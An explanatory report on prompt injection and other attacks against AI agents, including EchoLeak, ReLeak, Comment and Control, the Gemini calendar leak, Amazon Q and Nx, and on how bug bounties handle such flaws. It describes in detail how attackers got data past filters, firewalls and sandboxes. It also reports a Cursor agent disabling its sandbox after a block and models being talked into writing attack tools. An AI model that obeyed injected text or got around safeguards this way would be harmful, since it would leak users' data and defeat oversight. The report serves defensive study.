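# Security incidents involving generative AI agents, and how vendors run bug-bounty programmes for them

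## How agents can be attacked, and how vulnerability reports normally work

A generative AI agent is a software product in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Tools are functions that the agent can call to read from or change another system, for example to search a mailbox, open a web page or run code. The term "agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, gives a working definition of an agent as a system that pursues a goal for its user and calls on outside tools to reach it. This includes products as different as chat assistants with links to outside services, agents that browse the open web, and coding agents that work inside a developer's environment.

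Many of these products process text written by strangers and act with their users' permissions. Most security problems with agents start from that combination.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user tells a mail agent to go through the unread messages and confirm Thursday's meeting with anyone who asks about it. The model only takes in and produces text, so ordinary software around it, called the harness, operates the mailbox. The harness first assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. The model then produces a short piece of text that names a tool and what to do with it, in this case a search for unread mail. The harness runs the search and adds the messages to the prompt. The model uses this longer prompt to produce the next tool call, such as a reply to a colleague. The harness sends the reply and adds the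 result to the prompt. The loop continues until the model produces an answer for the user instead of another tool call.

The prompt now contains text from the developer, the user and anyone who wrote to the user that morning. A person could easily keep the three apart, but the model processes them as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. They predict the most likely next token from the text so far. Developers can train a model to prioritise their own instructions, or mark outside text as data, but he says these methods try to add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make.

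An attacker can give an agent instructions by hiding them in a message to its user. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email from an unknown sender with hidden instructions to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them. If the model treats those instructions as part of its task, it uses one tool to search the mailbox and another to send out the results. The attacker has not stolen a password or broken into the mail server, and both tools have worked as intended.

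Prompt injection, a term dating from 2022, is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the user types the text. For example, a customer might get an unauthorised refund by telling a shop's support agent that the refund limit in its instructions no longer applies. In indirect injection, the text is in content that the agent reads. David C describes a job applicant who hides a line in their CV telling the recruiter's system to approve them for interview.

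In a jailbreak, a user's prompt gets a model to produce content its maker has forbidden. *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (OpenAI, 2026) mentions a trivial case, a prompt that gets the model to use rude language. People often confuse jailbreaks with direct injections because the wording can be similar. It is more useful to distinguish attacks by who is affected. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot receives the forbidden text in their own session, whereas the victim of an indirect injection was only using the product.

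### Why a simple repair is not available

Prompt injection resembles an older attack, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database executes them. Programmers now prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the user's input separate from the command so that the database can never interpret the input as a command. David C argues that prompt injection has no equivalent remedy and may never have one. Filtering out known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" does little, because an attacker can reword them in endless ways.

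He proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Designers should therefore assume that a successful injection gives the attacker direct use of every tool the agent has.

This claim concerns only the model, and much of the damage depends on what surrounds the model. The Frontier Model Forum uses programmer Simon Willison's rule of thumb, the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The mail agent has all three. If its operator allows outgoing mail only to approved recipients, the theft fails even if the model follows the hidden instruction, but the agent also cannot answer a new customer. A more elaborate design is CaMeL, which turns the user's request into restricted code and tracks where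 each piece of data came from, so that ordinary software can block a forbidden step.

Attacks are harder to contain when an agent has memory. Some agents keep notes from one task to the next, and an injected instruction that enters those notes can affect the agent's work long after the original message is gone. An investigator who looks only at the day of a leak may miss the message that caused it.

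### Vulnerability, incident and abuse risk

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone break a security rule, whether or not anyone has used it. The formal definition in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, covers weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. It also covers conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy".

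An incident is an event in which harm or unauthorised access occurred on a real system, or somebody attempted it. If strangers can steer a mail agent through prompt injection, the agent has a vulnerability, although some vendors dispute that prompt injection counts as one. If the agent forwards a customer's private mail as a result, that is an incident. A researcher who gets the same result in a test mailbox has demonstrated the vulnerability without causing an incident.

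Some collections use "incident" more broadly. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) draws on the AI Incident Database, a public repository of AI failures, and notes that the database also covers harms such as discrimination and misinformation. The database's totals therefore don't measure how often agents have been attacked.

Google has a further category, the abuse risk, which its page *What is an abuse risk?* defines as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected manner. The page's example is a social network that lets people upload their contacts to see which friends have joined. The feature works as designed, but if lookups are not limited, a spammer could use it to build a large database of users. Under Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, a technique for getting large numbers of fake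 Google Maps reviews past the company's defences qualifies, but a report that one business has suspicious ratings does not.

Google requires a fix for a vulnerability, but an abuse risk is often inherent in a feature that people want, so the company keeps the feature and adds protections against misuse at scale. Its staff sort incoming reports into vulnerabilities, significant abuse risks and non-issues, and pass the abuse cases to specialists in its Trust & Safety team. Problems with agents can be hard to classify this way. A mail agent is meant to read mail from strangers and send mail on its user's behalf, but an attacker can combine these two features to steal information, which a security team would recognise as a security problem.

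### The life of an ordinary bug

Vendors learn of many flaws from outsiders. A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for valid vulnerability reports, while a disclosure programme accepts reports without paying. Procedures vary considerably between companies. *What to expect when reporting vulnerabilities to Microsoft* describes Microsoft's procedure in some detail, and that procedure is a good model of how the system works for conventional software.

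To report a flaw to Microsoft, such as one that lets an ordinary user gain administrator rights, a researcher describes it in the company's online portal in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. Microsoft's staff then triage the report, which means deciding whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and who must deal with it. They make a first check within about two US business days. If the report passes, it gets a case number and a case manager, and the team tries to reproduce the flaw, which takes from a few days to two weeks.

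What happens to a report next depends on the severity of the flaw. The industry usually measures this with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Condemns "Uncoordinated" Zero Day Disclosures* lists a flaw of this type in Microsoft Defender, the company's antivirus product, at 7.8, and a way around a protection in BitLocker disk encryption at 6.8. Microsoft also applies its own severity ratings. It sends "important" and "critical" cases to the engineers and closes those it rates low or moderate. The portal then shows the closed cases as "Complete", but Microsoft warns that this does not mean anyone has fixed the flaw.

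Writing the fix usually takes longest. A separate team decides on payment once the assessment is complete. Microsoft then releases the fix, often in its monthly update, and credits the researcher, who is now free to discuss the finding in public.

A published vulnerability normally gets a CVE, a public identifier that security teams and their scanning software use to track it. The Defender flaw is CVE-2026-41091. The CVE Program authorises organisations, many of them vendors, to assign these numbers. The organisation whose remit fits best gets the first opportunity, so a company often decides first whether a flaw in its own product gets a number. It may not base that decision solely on the type of technology, and the rules list artificial intelligence as an example. If a flaw is already public and the company declines to assign a number or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body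 within the programme must examine the matter. Once an organisation discloses a flaw to which it has assigned a number, it should publish the catalogue entry within 24 hours and must do so within 72.

This process depends on the researcher keeping the flaw private until the fix is ready, a practice known as coordinated disclosure. Microsoft reserves the right to refuse bounties to researchers who disclose a flaw earlier, and to exclude them from its programmes. The flaws on the magazine's list became public without coordinated disclosure, and Microsoft said its security teams had been "working around the clock" on them.

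### Two assumptions that agents strain

The procedure relies on bugs being repeatable. With a conventional flaw, the same input to the same version of the software usually gives the same result, so the vendor's engineer can see what the researcher saw. But a language model selects its output by probability, so the same hidden instruction may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. To qualify for OpenAI's safety bounty, an attack in which a third party's text hijacks a user's agent must therefore work at least 50% of the time.

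A threshold gives reviewers something to test, but it is only a rough measure of danger. An injection that works once in ten attempts falls well short of OpenAI's figure, yet if it were sent to a thousand people with the same agent, it would succeed about a hundred times. An engineer who tries it five times also has a 59% chance of never seeing it work, if each attempt is independent.

Even specialists find a failed attack hard to interpret. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) test coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. They point out that when a previously successful attack fails on reuse, testers cannot tell whether the weakness is gone or the attack just no longer fits the target. They therefore record why each attack succeeded, under what condition, and what evidence would refute the explanation, which is much more than a normal bug report requires.

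The procedure also depends on somebody being able to patch the flaw. In conventional software, a programmer finds the faulty lines, changes them and checks that the old attack no longer works. Further training may make a model less likely to follow a particular hidden instruction, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will resist the same instruction worded differently. Piao and colleagues list whether models can be "patched" at all as an open question in the field.

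Bounty and catalogue rules still rely on flaws having distinct fixes. OpenAI considers rewarding flaws outside its listed categories if the researcher can point to "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The CVE Program does not require a fix to exist before a flaw gets a number, but it tells organisations to distinguish vulnerabilities by whether each can be fixed independently. It is unclear whether two injections that are worded differently but exploit the same missing boundary count as one vulnerability or two. The programme also advises that, in most cases, bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not be treated as a vulnerability, and a filter that looks for injected instructions seems to be one such technique.

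Agents are also ordinary software with ordinary bugs. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) separates flaws that a model's action triggers from other flaws in products built around language models, and its test collection holds 41 of the former and 75 of the latter. These figures don't measure how common each type is, because the collection exists to test automatic repair, but they do show that many weaknesses in AI products can still go through the usual reporting process without difficulty. Even an injection may have a conventional fix if the vendor can remove a tool or block the route by which data leaves.

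### Where incidents come from

The evidence on agents covers three kinds of event. In the first, researchers attack products in use, under test conditions, and publish their results. In the second, criminals attack real people and companies. In the third, an agent does something its user or operator had not permitted, without any attacker being involved. According to the Frontier Model Forum, this can happen when an agent tries to fulfil a harmless request in a way the user did not intend. Such an action can do as much damage as an attack, but it leaves no hostile text for investigators to find, and a bounty programme may never receive a report because only the customer saw what happened.

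## Attacks that researchers have demonstrated on agents in use

A demonstration on a real product proves that an attack can work on the version tested, but not that anyone has used it on a victim. Unless the researchers repeat the attack and count the failures, readers can't tell how often it works. Vendors also change hosted products without notice, so that version may be gone by the time the public hears about the attack.

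Demonstrations are still the best evidence of how attacks on agents work, because researchers publish the steps and victims rarely do.

### An office assistant: EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant inside Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. When an employee asks it to summarise recent mail or find out what the company knows about a project, Copilot searches the messages and files the employee has permission to open. It then copies relevant passages into the model's prompt, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. Because the search covers the inbox, anyone who knows the employee's address can email them text that Copilot may retrieve.

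In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security firm Aim Security, found a way to steal data through this search. They named the attack EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs it from Aim Labs' description. The attacker has no account at the company and cannot use the victim's Copilot, but can email an employee.

EchoLeak got past all three of Microsoft's relevant protections: a classifier that screened incoming text for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser rule that allowed the answer window to load content only from approved addresses.

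The classifier could catch crude commands addressed to an AI, so the researchers worded their email as a normal business request to its human recipient, and the classifier let it through. They also included a request to leave the email out of any answer, which concealed the source. The attack took effect only when the employee asked Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email along with confidential material. The model then followed the email's instructions and picked out sensitive details.

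Copilot could not send mail on its own, so the researchers had it write the stolen details into a web address in its answer. Whoever runs the server at that address can read the details as soon as any computer requests it. Microsoft's filter removed links in the most common format, but the researchers used a less common one that it did not recognise.

The attack still depended on the employee clicking the link. To remove that step, the researchers had the model present the address as an image, which the answer window tries to load automatically. The browser rule blocked the request because the attacker's server was not on the approved list. But the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request, so the researchers sent the request through that service, and the data reached their server. The employee would have seen at most a broken image.

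EchoLeak counts as zero-click because the victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. However, the victim does have to ask Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the email, and the attacker cannot control when that happens.

Microsoft registered the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 and gave it a CVSS score of 9.3 (critical). The US National Vulnerability Database, which assesses flaws independently, scored it 7.5 (high). According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), both records describe a flaw that an attacker can reach over the network without privileges or user action. Microsoft finished the fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The details became public on 11 June. The company reported no known exploitation against customers.

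Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which a prompt injection took data out of an AI system in production. Willison (2025), who proposed the "lethal trifecta" rule, describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. In the pattern he describes, the data leaves when the user clicks a link, so EchoLeak's main advance seems to be that it needs no click. Reddy and Gujral's subtitle also calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit. The product was real, but according to Microsoft no customer lost data.

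### Later attacks on the same assistant

According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft began stripping the uncommon link format and embedded images from outside content after EchoLeak. These changes blocked particular routes but did not fix the underlying weakness, and researchers later found other routes.

In June 2026 the security firm Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, which The Next Web describes as a chain of three bugs in Microsoft Copilot's search function. If the victim clicked once on a link the attacker had prepared, the attack could take emails, calendar entries and indexed files. The link led to a genuine microsoft.com address, so tools that look for suspicious sites were unlikely to flag it. In August Varonis disclosed CoSnitch, another chain of flaws in Copilot. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that CoSnitch combined malicious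 links with planted entries in the assistant's long-term memory. Microsoft has patched CoSnitch.

The closest successor to EchoLeak came from the same research team, which now belongs to Cato Networks. On 3 December 2026 the team published three zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot under the name ReLeak. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains, the attacks all start with an email whose instructions get past Microsoft's injection defences, but they differ in how the data leaves:

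- In the first, Copilot puts confidential details into the address of an image. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, fetches the address and so passes the details to the attacker's server.
- In the second, Copilot creates a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file that contains such an address. Microsoft's background systems process the file and request the address. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* adds that this can happen after the conversation has ended.
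- In the third, Copilot runs program code that sends the data straight to an outside server. Microsoft's documentation stated that the isolated environment for such code blocked outgoing traffic.

The first attack closely resembles the last step of EchoLeak, with Bing in place of Teams. In both cases, a trusted Microsoft service made a web request that the attacker could not have made directly.

Cato's researchers reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026, and Microsoft patched them between 17 September and 15 November. Only one had a full public catalogue entry, with a score of 8.6, when the findings appeared. Cato knew of no affected customers. Its researchers had not run the three attacks together but said an attacker could combine them.

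Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells security products, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the finding that a single email could again be enough for an attack, about eighteen months after EchoLeak became public, gives it some support. Three successful attacks don't show whether Copilot has become harder to attack overall. The team used AI agents to generate and test its malicious prompts, and a fair comparison with 2025 would require knowing how many attempts failed.

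### Coding agents on GitHub

Many software projects hosted on GitHub accept contributions from strangers, who can open an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). The GitHub Actions service can start an automated job when this happens, and some maintainers use it to run an AI agent that reviews the change or works on the issue. The job often has access to credentials, such as the key the agent uses to reach its language model and a token that lets it write to the project.

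In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan showed that outsiders could extract such credentials through three agents, made by Anthropic, Google and GitHub. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, he worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. Guan named the method "Comment and Control" after command-and-control servers, which criminals use to direct hijacked computers. His attack needs no such server because the instructions and the stolen credentials travel through GitHub.

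The simplest version of the attack worked on Claude Code Security Review, Anthropic's agent for checking pull requests. In an account reposted as ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli* (2026), Guan explains that the software around the agent copied the pull request's title straight into the prompt. The software also gave the agent a tool for running commands, and the agent's process inherited all the job's credentials. Guan put instructions in a title, and the agent followed them, collected the credentials and posted them as a "security finding" in a comment on the pull request. The credentials also appeared in the job's log, which few people read.

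Google's Gemini CLI Action, an agent for routine coding tasks, was harder to manipulate. Guan's team opened an issue and then added comments that reinforced it, until the agent publicly posted its own key.

GitHub's Copilot agent starts work only when someone at the project assigns an issue to it. Guan hid his instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub's website does not display. The person assigning it would have seen only a harmless request. GitHub had also put three barriers around the agent:

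- A filter removed credentials from the process in which the agent's commands ran. Other processes on the same machine still held them, and the agent's commands could read them there.
- A scanner checked outgoing code for text in the format of a known credential. The agent had encoded the credentials, so the scanner found no match.
- A firewall limited connections to approved sites. GitHub was necessarily one of them, and the agent sent the credentials out in an ordinary pull request.

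GitHub warns in its documentation that sophisticated attacks may bypass this firewall, which covers only processes the agent starts through its command tool. Guan's data left through a connection the agent requires for its normal work, so he did not need a sophisticated bypass.

Some projects with these agents were not exposed, because GitHub by default withholds a project's credentials from jobs triggered by a pull request from a stranger's copy of the project. Maintainers can override this, and Guan says that some do, but his demonstration cannot show how many.

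The vendors' repairs were narrow. Anthropic scored the flaw in its agent at 9.4 and said it had not designed the tool to withstand prompt injection. It then blocked the command that Guan had used to list the credentials. Guan says another command gives the same result, but SecurityWeek notes that he did not attempt a full attack on the repaired version, so his claim is plausible but not yet demonstrated. Google added warnings to its agent's standing instructions but left its tools unchanged. GitHub described the exposure as a known limitation of its design and said it was looking for ways to restrict it. All three companies paid for the reports, but The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* found that none had published an advisory or assigned a CVE.

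Guan argues that prompt injection here is not a bug, because an agent that reviews pull requests has to read their titles. That fairly describes the model's part in the attack, but the credentials are a separate problem with a more conventional remedy. An operator can give an agent an allowlist, which permits only the commands its job requires, without having to anticipate every command an attacker might try. Anthropic's fix was a blocklist, which forbids known bad commands and permits everything else. An agent that only summarises issues also doesn't need a token that can change the project.

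### A calendar invitation and a web page

The third case involves Google's Gemini, a personal assistant that can read a user's calendar and add events to it. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes how researchers at Miggo Security used both abilities to read a user's private meetings.

The attacker sends the target a calendar invitation with instructions in the description field. The instructions have no effect until the user asks Gemini an ordinary question, such as whether there are any meetings on Tuesday. To answer, Gemini reads the day's events, including the attacker's invitation. It then follows the instructions by summarising all the user's meetings for that day and writing the summary into the description of a new calendar event. The user receives a harmless reply.

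According to Miggo, the attacker could open the new event and read the summary in many company calendars. The attack would not work against everyone, because companies share their calendars differently. Google has since blocked it. Dataconomy (2026) notes that another security firm, SafeBreach, had already shown publicly that a malicious invitation, the same entry point Miggo used, could take control of Gemini's agents and leak data.

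Unlike EchoLeak, which needed a web address to carry its data, the Gemini attack used no link or outside server, so a filter for suspicious links would have found nothing to remove. Gemini only created a calendar event, which users often ask it to do.

Attackers may also be able to extract data through a tool that can only read. In July 2026, Willison (2026) described an attack on the tool that Anthropic's Claude uses to fetch web pages. The attacker's web page carried a claim that Claude had to follow alphabetical links, one letter at a time, to find the user's profile. Each link Claude opened sent a request to the attacker's server, and together the requests spelled out personal details. The researchers obtained a user's name, home city and employer this way. Their site showed the instructions only to Claude, so a person who checked the address would not have seen them. Anthropic responded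 by preventing the tool from following links in the pages it fetches.

### Ordinary software flaws in agent products

Other weaknesses in agents are ordinary bugs, often missing or incomplete checks in the software around the model.

Claude for Chrome is an extension that lets Claude act in a user's browser. In July 2026, Manifold Security reported that the extension waited for a click before starting any of nine built-in tasks but never checked that the click came from a person. Another extension in the same browser could fake the click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Manifold rates the flaw as high in severity, or critical if the user has allowed Claude to act without asking (Constantin, *AI agent security*, 2026). The attacker does not need to deceive the model but must first get the victim to install a hostile extension, which is a substantial obstacle.

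Coding assistants have had similar problems with their built-in browsers. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reports on Forever Security's tests of those four products and Claude Desktop. A normal browser enforces security rules, such as preventing a file on the user's computer from reading the user's other files. The vendors had relaxed some of these rules so that their assistants could preview a developer's work, and Forever found a way past at least one rule in every product.

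In three of them, an attacker could steal passwords and access keys from anywhere on the disk if a developer opened a malicious project and clicked on one file. VS Code and Claude Desktop checked that a previewed page stayed within its project folder, but the check did not cover background scripts started by the page, which could read other files. Codex had no folder check. Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports, saying that a developer must first confirm that they trust a project. Forever replies that an assistant is unusable without that confirmation, so everyone gives it. Codex and VS Code still had no fix on 29 October 2026.

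The attack on Cursor combined an injection with an ordinary permission problem. A web page displayed a harmless button but contained a hidden command for the agent. The agent asked to run the command, and the developer approved it by pressing Enter. Cursor's sandbox, which confines the programs an agent runs, blocked the command. Without instructions from the page to do so, the agent then turned off the sandbox and tried again. In the test, the command only opened the calculator. The attack depends on the model and does not work every time. Cursor patched the flaw on 1 October, three weeks after Forever reported it.

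Other weaknesses are in the cloud services that companies use to run their agents. In January 2026, The Hacker News reported the security firm XM Cyber's finding that a person with minimal permissions in Google's Vertex AI could take over more powerful accounts that the service manages. The attacker might then be able to read every chat session. Google said the services were working as intended.

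### What the attacks have in common

The main injection attacks all meet the three conditions of Willison's rule: untrusted content, private data and a way out.

| Attack | Where the hostile text enters | What the agent can reach | How the data leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An email | The employee's mail and files | An image request through Microsoft Teams |
| Comment and Control | Titles, issues and comments on GitHub | Keys and access tokens | A comment, log or pull request on GitHub |
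| Gemini calendar attack | A calendar invitation | The user's private meetings | A new calendar event |
| Claude web-fetch attack | A web page | Personal details of the user | A series of page requests |

Vendors have mostly responded by closing the route in the last column. This is often the easiest part to change, because an assistant that can't read incoming mail or the user's files loses much of its purpose. But there are many possible routes. ReLeak alone used three, and the attacks on GitHub and Gemini sent data through functions that the agents need for everyday work.

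Guan expects the same pattern in any agent that combines untrusted input with tools and secrets, including agents that answer email or deploy software. He tested only three products, but the attacks on Copilot and Gemini support his broader claim. Willison's three conditions are less useful for ordinary software flaws. The fake click in Claude for Chrome needed no hostile text, so a company that checked only for those conditions could miss it.

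*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email with visually hidden instructions caused the agent to find sensitive messages and send their contents to an outside address. The paper reports that the researchers had a 100% success rate in repeated controlled tests, but the result may not hold for other inboxes, requests or versions of the agent.

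Attacks like ShadowLeak could go unnoticed because the agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the request that carried the data away did not pass through the user's browser or their company's computers. Security staff who monitored only those systems might have found no trace of it. The value of a vendor's statement that it knows of no exploitation of a hosted agent depends on which requests the vendor recorded and whether anyone searched those records for signs of the attack.

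## Malicious attacks reported outside the laboratory

Researchers usually attack an agent by giving it hostile text to read. In the best-documented criminal attacks, however, attackers first obtained an access token and used it to put malicious code into software that developers install. In one case the code contained instructions for an AI agent, and in another it used the agents it found on the victim's computer. Other reports describe attackers manipulating a working agent directly, but in much less detail.

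### Tampered agent software: Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer, the coding assistant of Amazon Web Services (AWS), is available as an extension for the VS Code editor. In July 2025 an attacker inserted instructions for the assistant into the extension, and AWS then distributed the altered version to its customers.

AWS develops the extension as open-source software on GitHub. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the project's build system held a GitHub token with inappropriate permissions. The attacker used it to add code to the project, and the next release, version 1.84.0, included that code automatically.

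AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) reports that the code contained a prompt instructing the assistant to delete the developer's local files and cloud resources, including stored data, virtual servers and user accounts. The prompt described this as a cleaning task. A developer with broad access to a company's cloud could have lost a great deal.

The attacker's code contained a syntax error and did not run, so nobody lost anything. AWS says it inspected the code and found that it had changed no customer's systems. The company revoked the token, withdrew the release and published a clean version, 1.85.0. It registered the flaw as CVE-2025-8217 and told customers to remove the old version, which still contained the inactive code. The bulletin does not include the number of people who had installed that version.

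Because of the error, it is unclear whether Amazon Q would have obeyed the prompt. The case still shows a way around vendors' defences against prompt injection. Those defences examine outside content such as mail and web pages, but this prompt arrived as part of the product.

In its first bulletin on the attack, on 23 July, AWS described an "attempted" code change that had not affected end users, but by 25 July it had confirmed that the malicious code went out with the extension. CyberInsider reports that security researcher Michael Bargury reconstructed the timeline from GitHub's activity records and found that the attack seemed to have begun on 13 July, ten days before the bulletin. McLaughlin also reported, in *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool*, that the company was slow to disclose the attack. The attacker claimed to want to expose "AI security theater", which,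 if true, would mean they wanted the attack to be noticed.

### Malware that used agents already on the machine: Nx

Nx is a popular build tool that JavaScript developers download from npm, a public registry of software packages. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of several Nx packages there. The versions stayed available for four hours, according to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the Nx project's own account.

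The attackers got in through an automated job on GitHub. Wiz's *s1ngularity* explains that anyone could write a command into the title of a pull request, and the job would execute it with a token that could change the project. The attackers used this flaw to steal the token with which Nx published its packages. Guan later used pull request titles to attack Claude Code Security Review, but the break-in at Nx involved no language model. Ordinary software executed text as a command, which is an old and well-understood kind of bug.

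Once a developer installed a malicious version, it searched the computer for access tokens, cryptocurrency wallets and the SSH keys that developers use to log in to other machines. It also looked for the command-line agents Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If the malware found one, it ran the agent with an option that turns off permission requests and a prompt to search the disk for valuable files. The malware then uploaded what it had collected to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account.

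An agent is useful to a malware author because it can search for files from a plain-English description, whereas conventional malware needs a list of places to search. The search also comes from a program that the targeted developer installed and trusts.

It is less clear how much the agents contributed to this attack. Wiz saw the technique succeed in hundreds of cases and saw AI providers' safeguards stop it in others. McCarty (2025), in *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, examined the prompts and concluded that they were not very effective. Both findings can be true, because the malware reached thousands of computers and a weak prompt could still work on several hundred of them. Calculating a success rate would require knowing how many of those computers had an agent installed.

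The most serious damage came from the stolen tokens. GitHub removed the public repositories, but anyone who had already copied a token could still use it. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked on the morning of 28 August, more than 24 hours after the removal, and almost 80% on the evening of the 29th. GitHub then revoked tokens in bulk, which left about 5% valid. In a second phase of the attack, the attackers used compromised accounts to make the owners' private repositories public, and Wiz found thousands of working credentials in those too. One organisation had more than 700 repositories exposed.

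Published figures for the attack differ greatly because they measure different things. *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) gives the largest figure, which is the normal number of downloads.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 million | Downloads of Nx in a normal week | Gooding and colleagues |
| Thousands | Developers' computers that the malware compromised | McCarty |
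| Hundreds | Cases in which the malware's use of an AI agent succeeded | Wiz |
| At least 480 | GitHub accounts that exposed private repositories in the second phase | Wiz |
| Over 6,700 | Private repositories exposed in the second phase | Wiz |

Only the third row concerns agents. The weekly download figure is a poor guide to the number of victims, because four hours is only about 2% of a week. If downloads were spread evenly, about 110,000 would have happened in that period, and many of those would have been of older, clean versions.

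Nx now requires a person to approve each release. It has also adopted npm's Trusted Publishers system, which lets a project publish without a long-lived token that someone could steal. These measures, which are unrelated to AI, address how the attackers got in.

### Attacks reported in 2026

Attackers also targeted the software that connects applications to language models. According to Larsen's summary of Google's AI threat tracker for the second quarter of 2026, a group known as TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM, a widely used library of this kind. The group wanted cloud credentials and access keys for AI services. Such a library is an attractive target because a company may use it to route requests to several AI providers and keep all their keys in one place.

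SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* links the compromised versions of LiteLLM to a breach at Mercor, a company that supplies data to major AI laboratories. The breach raised fears that outsiders had seen information about contractors and details of how the laboratories prepare their training data. Meta paused its work with Mercor as a result. SC Media describes the exposure only as possible, so the report does not establish that any laboratory's secrets were lost.

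The LiteLLM attack could affect an agent's operator without anyone manipulating the agent. A case at Meta seems to have involved the agent more directly. The security firm IOActive (2026), citing press coverage of Meta's support bot, reports that attackers took over Instagram accounts. IOActive uses the case to argue for least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its job requires.

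That principle is hard to apply to customer support. An assistant that helps people who are locked out of their accounts may need the power to restore access, and a thief can make the same request as the owner. The attacker talks to the assistant directly and the victim takes no part in the conversation, so removing hostile text from mail and web pages would not help. A separate identity check might help if the model could not skip it.

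Pavanello (2026) describes an attack on xAI's model Grok that researchers documented on 4 May 2026. The attacker wrote the instructions in Morse code, which got them past simple input filters, and Grok decoded and followed them. Pavanello discusses the case under cryptocurrency drains, so the target was probably cryptocurrency that Grok could help to move. Encoding an instruction defeats a word filter just as rewording does, and Grok can read many other codes and languages.

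Of these cases, the Instagram and Grok attacks are the most similar to those researchers have demonstrated, and the least well documented. The companies involved in the Amazon Q and Nx incidents published accounts of what went wrong, and outside specialists examined the code. The accounts of the Instagram and Grok attacks are second-hand and much shorter, so they are weak evidence of how such attacks work or how much their victims lost.

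### Agents as attackers' tools

In another group of cases, the attacker is the agent's user. The agent does what its user asks, and the victim may not use AI at all. A company can't protect itself from such attacks by securing its own agents, although the AI provider may be able to detect the misuse and close the account.

The largest such case in SC Media's article is a breach of several Mexican government agencies. The attackers used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT to automate reconnaissance (the search for weak points in a network) and to develop exploits (code that takes advantage of those weak points). The breach exposed about 150 GB of tax and voter data. The amount of data doesn't measure what AI added, because skilled attackers could have stolen it without AI, perhaps more slowly. SC Media's article presents the time and effort saved as the main lesson, but testing that would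 require knowing how long a similar intrusion takes without AI.

Talos, Cisco's threat research group, has more direct evidence, because it reviewed prompts that attackers wrote. In activity it calls Hephaestus, the attackers avoided refusals by describing each step with neutral verbs. The agents carried out a series of requests that seemed innocent without the context that would have revealed the attackers' purpose. Another attacker was building a tool for denial-of-service attacks, which overload a website with traffic. He said at first that he was testing the protection on his own home network. After some discussion, the model accepted this and began to write the tool.

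Talos judged that this second attacker did not understand programming deeply. Denial-of-service tools are old, so the attacker's apparent lack of skill matters more than the tool itself. If people with little skill can now make such tools by conversing with an AI, more people can attempt these attacks. One case does not show how many will, or whether their tools work well enough to do damage.

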